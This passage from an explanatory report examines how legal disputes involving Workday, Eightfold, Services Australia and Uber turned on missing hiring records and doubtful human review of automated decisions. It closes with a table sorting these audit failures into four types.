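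Workday's most serious argument is that, for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, "there is no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data from the employers and Workday doesn't include it, and gave no opinion on whether the software caused the rejections. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age, but the plaintiffs would have to be able to get them.

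Workday also compares employers that had enabled one of the disputed features with employers that hadn't. In their declarations, the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had and nearly 500 that hadn't. Fewer than one in five of these employers could therefore have used the features on them, which is evidence against the assumption that every rejection on Workday's platform came from AI.

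The comparison is much weaker as evidence that the tools are harmless, because employers reject most applications with or without them. Suppose a tool halved an older applicant's chance of an interview, from 4% to 2%. If she sent 100 applications to employers without the tool and 100 to employers with it, she would get about four interviews from the first group and two from the second, and would describe both experiences as almost constant rejection. A researcher would need about 1,100 applications to each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

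Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. Nearly four years into the case, the parties still disagree about whether the software scored most of these applicants. An employer with a complete log could search it to find out whether the software scored the applicants for its own vacancies.

### The Eightfold lawsuit and what the software read

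Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* describes a second US case, filed on 20 January 2026, in which two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, whose software scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success. They argue that the scores and profiles are "consumer reports" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that gives people rights over files that companies compile about them, such as background checks. If so, applicants should have been notified, asked for permission and given a way to dispute mistakes. The lawsuit does not accuse Eightfold of discrimination.

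The plaintiffs say Eightfold takes data from online sources, including social media profiles, and sells tools that rank candidates. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) names Microsoft, Chevron and Bayer among Eightfold's customers. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) says the software allegedly labels people "team player" or "introvert" before anyone at the employer reads their applications. The case began in a California state court and now has a federal case number.

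In April Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports the company's argument that the law doesn't apply to software that employers use internally to analyse information people provide. Eightfold says it supplies software and isn't a consumer reporting agency.

The two sides describe the software's inputs differently. If it reads only what applicants submit, it looks more like a sorting tool inside the employer's own system than a background check, which it resembles more if it also reads their social media profiles. A record of the inputs for one application would considerably narrow this factual dispute, but the legal question would remain.

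A log that lists only the CV wouldn't prove that the software used nothing else, because the software might not record its other sources. An assessor could test this by inventing an applicant, putting a qualification on a public web page about that person but not in the CV, and checking whether it appears in the profile that the software produces. If it does, the software read the page. Its absence would be much weaker evidence that the software uses only the CV, because the software may still read other sites.

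No court has yet used hiring records to decide either 2026 dispute. In Mobley's case, the parties have spent much of the year arguing about who must produce the records. The Eightfold plaintiffs complain that applicants never had the chance to see and correct their records.

### Eleven overturned promotions in Australia

In December 2020 Services Australia, the government agency that pays welfare benefits, advertised a large recruitment round. A contractor ran it online, using AI-assisted and automated selection. Candidates took psychometric tests, completed questionnaires and recorded video answers alone. Staff who miss out on a promotion in the Australian Public Service can ask the Merit Protection Commissioner for a review, in which a committee reconsiders whether the agency chose the best person.

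Committees overturned 12 promotion decisions in the year to June 2022, 11 of them from this round, according to The Mandarin's *Third-party AI throws spanner in works for fair APS recruitment process*. The article refers to 576 decisions that the Commissioner took up for review and an overturn rate of 4.46%, but 12 out of 576 is 2.1%. A rate of 4.46% would fit about 269 decisions, so the Commissioner probably left out cases that ended without a ruling. Government News gives a figure of 866, which counts applications for review.

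The overall rate wasn't extraordinary. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Merit in the APS* reports that committees overturned 11 of 355 decisions in 2024–25, about 3%. The concentration in 2021–22 matters much more, because all other recruitment exercises in the public service combined produced only one overturned decision that year.

The Commissioner, Linda Waugh, attributed the trouble to "unintentional issues" with AI and automated selection. Her November 2022 guidance suggests what she had in mind. Its central requirement is a "clear demonstrated connection" between the qualities a tool assesses and those the job needs (quoted in Macdonald, 2022, *Merit protection commissioner releases new guidance on AI recruitment*). It also warns that "incorrect or negligent use" of these tools can get in the way of choosing on merit (quoted in Government News, *New guidelines warn AI can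 result in unfair recruitment decisions*).

This case is better evidence about accuracy than the American ones, because somebody with authority reassessed the candidates and reached a different answer. The committees' work resembles the second reading at Northmere, except that they reviewed only challenged decisions, while Northmere's readers took a random sample. Eleven is therefore a minimum and can't be used to calculate an error rate for the round. An overturned decision also doesn't establish whether the fault lay with the software, the contractor's setup, or the agency's willingness to accept the results.

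The guidance appeared nearly two years after the job advertisement. The agency could have found the problem before the round began by asking a panel to pick 30 strong candidates from an earlier round and having them take the new tests. If the tools wrongly marked down one strong candidate in ten, a trial of that size would have had a 96% chance of catching at least one such mistake. The panel would then have had to find out why it happened, and a requirement to show how each test relates to the job would have given the panel a starting point.

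Riotact (2022) reported that 15 of 66 Australian government agencies surveyed that year had used AI-assisted or automated recruitment tools in the previous year. The Australian Public Service Commission has since issued its own guidance on AI in recruitment. In describing that guidance, the law firm Holding Redlich lists a review by the Merit Protection Commissioner among the risks for agencies with weak oversight. The firm also notes that Australia has no reported case yet of discrimination by a biased AI hiring system.

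### The reviewers Uber couldn't vouch for

The Uber drivers who went to court in Amsterdam had lost their accounts and most of their income from the platform. The court had to decide whether a company's claim of human review was true, a question that comes up constantly in hiring, although this case was about dismissal. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber told the drivers that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud, and they had no personal contact with anyone there. They asked how Uber had used their data.

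Uber argued that Article 22 of the GDPR, on solely automated decisions, didn't apply to its deactivation of drivers because employees on a risk team had reviewed the cases. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected that argument on 4 April 2023. Uber hadn't explained what qualifications or knowledge those employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deactivating them, so the judges concluded that human involvement in the decisions was little more than symbolic.

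The law firm BDK Advokati, in *Uber judgment*, values the ruling for its detail on what genuine human involvement should include. The Dutch legal scholar Metikoš (2023) discusses it alongside two other judgments the court gave the same day. Since the SCHUFA judgment eight months later, companies that create scores and companies that act on them have both had less room to claim that the other makes the decision.

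Uber lost the point because it couldn't show what each employee had done. The court didn't find that the employees never opened the drivers' files, and they may have read every one. But a company that claims its employees reviewed the files is in the best position to keep evidence that they did.

An assessor could have warned Uber by choosing 20 deactivations and asking for the same information on each: the reviewing employee's name and training, the evidence they opened, how long they took, their reasons, and any reply from the driver. She would also have asked how often the team cleared drivers the software had flagged. If the team had cleared some and could explain why, Uber would have had much better evidence of real review than a description of its procedures. If it had cleared none, she could have tested the team with a few invented cases in which the alarm was obviously false.

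The Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber couldn't use trade secrets to withhold information that drivers needed to understand an algorithmic decision. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the ruling, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

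### Sorting the failures

Most of these failures belong to one of four types, and Northmere had all four.

| Failure | Closest dispute | At Northmere | A test that finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | Workday says nothing shows that its AI scored most of the 15,000 applicants | 40 applications with no scoring entry | Compare the log with a count from another system |
| A record that nobody can link to a person | In Mobley's case, the data has no ages, so the expert couldn't compare older and younger applicants | 290 entries naming a reviewer who was on leave | Trace entries to real applicants and to the staff who acted |
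| A reviewer without power | iTutorGroup's software allegedly rejected people at once, before anyone could step in | One reviewer who could only confirm rejections | Ask each reviewer to reverse a rejection in a test copy |
| A reviewer who did not look | Uber couldn't show that its risk team did more than go along with the software | 70% of scored rejections with no record of an opening | Check opening times, then plant mistakes |

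The disputes support the third row least. An instant rejection leaves a reviewer no time to act, but the iTutorGroup case does not establish that the company had assigned one. The Polish job centre staff whose managers discouraged overrides are a clearer example of reviewers who lacked power in practice.

Services Australia doesn't fit the table because the tests could still have measured the wrong qualities even if its contractor had kept a perfect log and a recruiter had considered every result. The agency needed someone to compare the candidates the tools selected with an independent judgement of the candidates.

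Missing records also hurt whichever side has the burden of proof, and that varies by place. In Mobley's case, the plaintiffs will have to prove that Workday's AI didn't recommend them, so every missing score weakens an applicant's case. In Amsterdam, Uber had to show that its reviewers were real, so gaps in the records counted against the company. Colorado's presumption will put employers in the same position from January. An employer that hires in several places can't know in advance whether a gap in its log will help or hurt it.

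The type of failure also determines the remedy. More detailed logging won't help a reviewer who has no way to override the system, and training won't help if the system emails applicants its decision before the reviewer starts work. If there is no record, an assessor can't yet tell whether the reviewer looked at the application, so the employer has to fix the log first and then test the reviewers over a new period.
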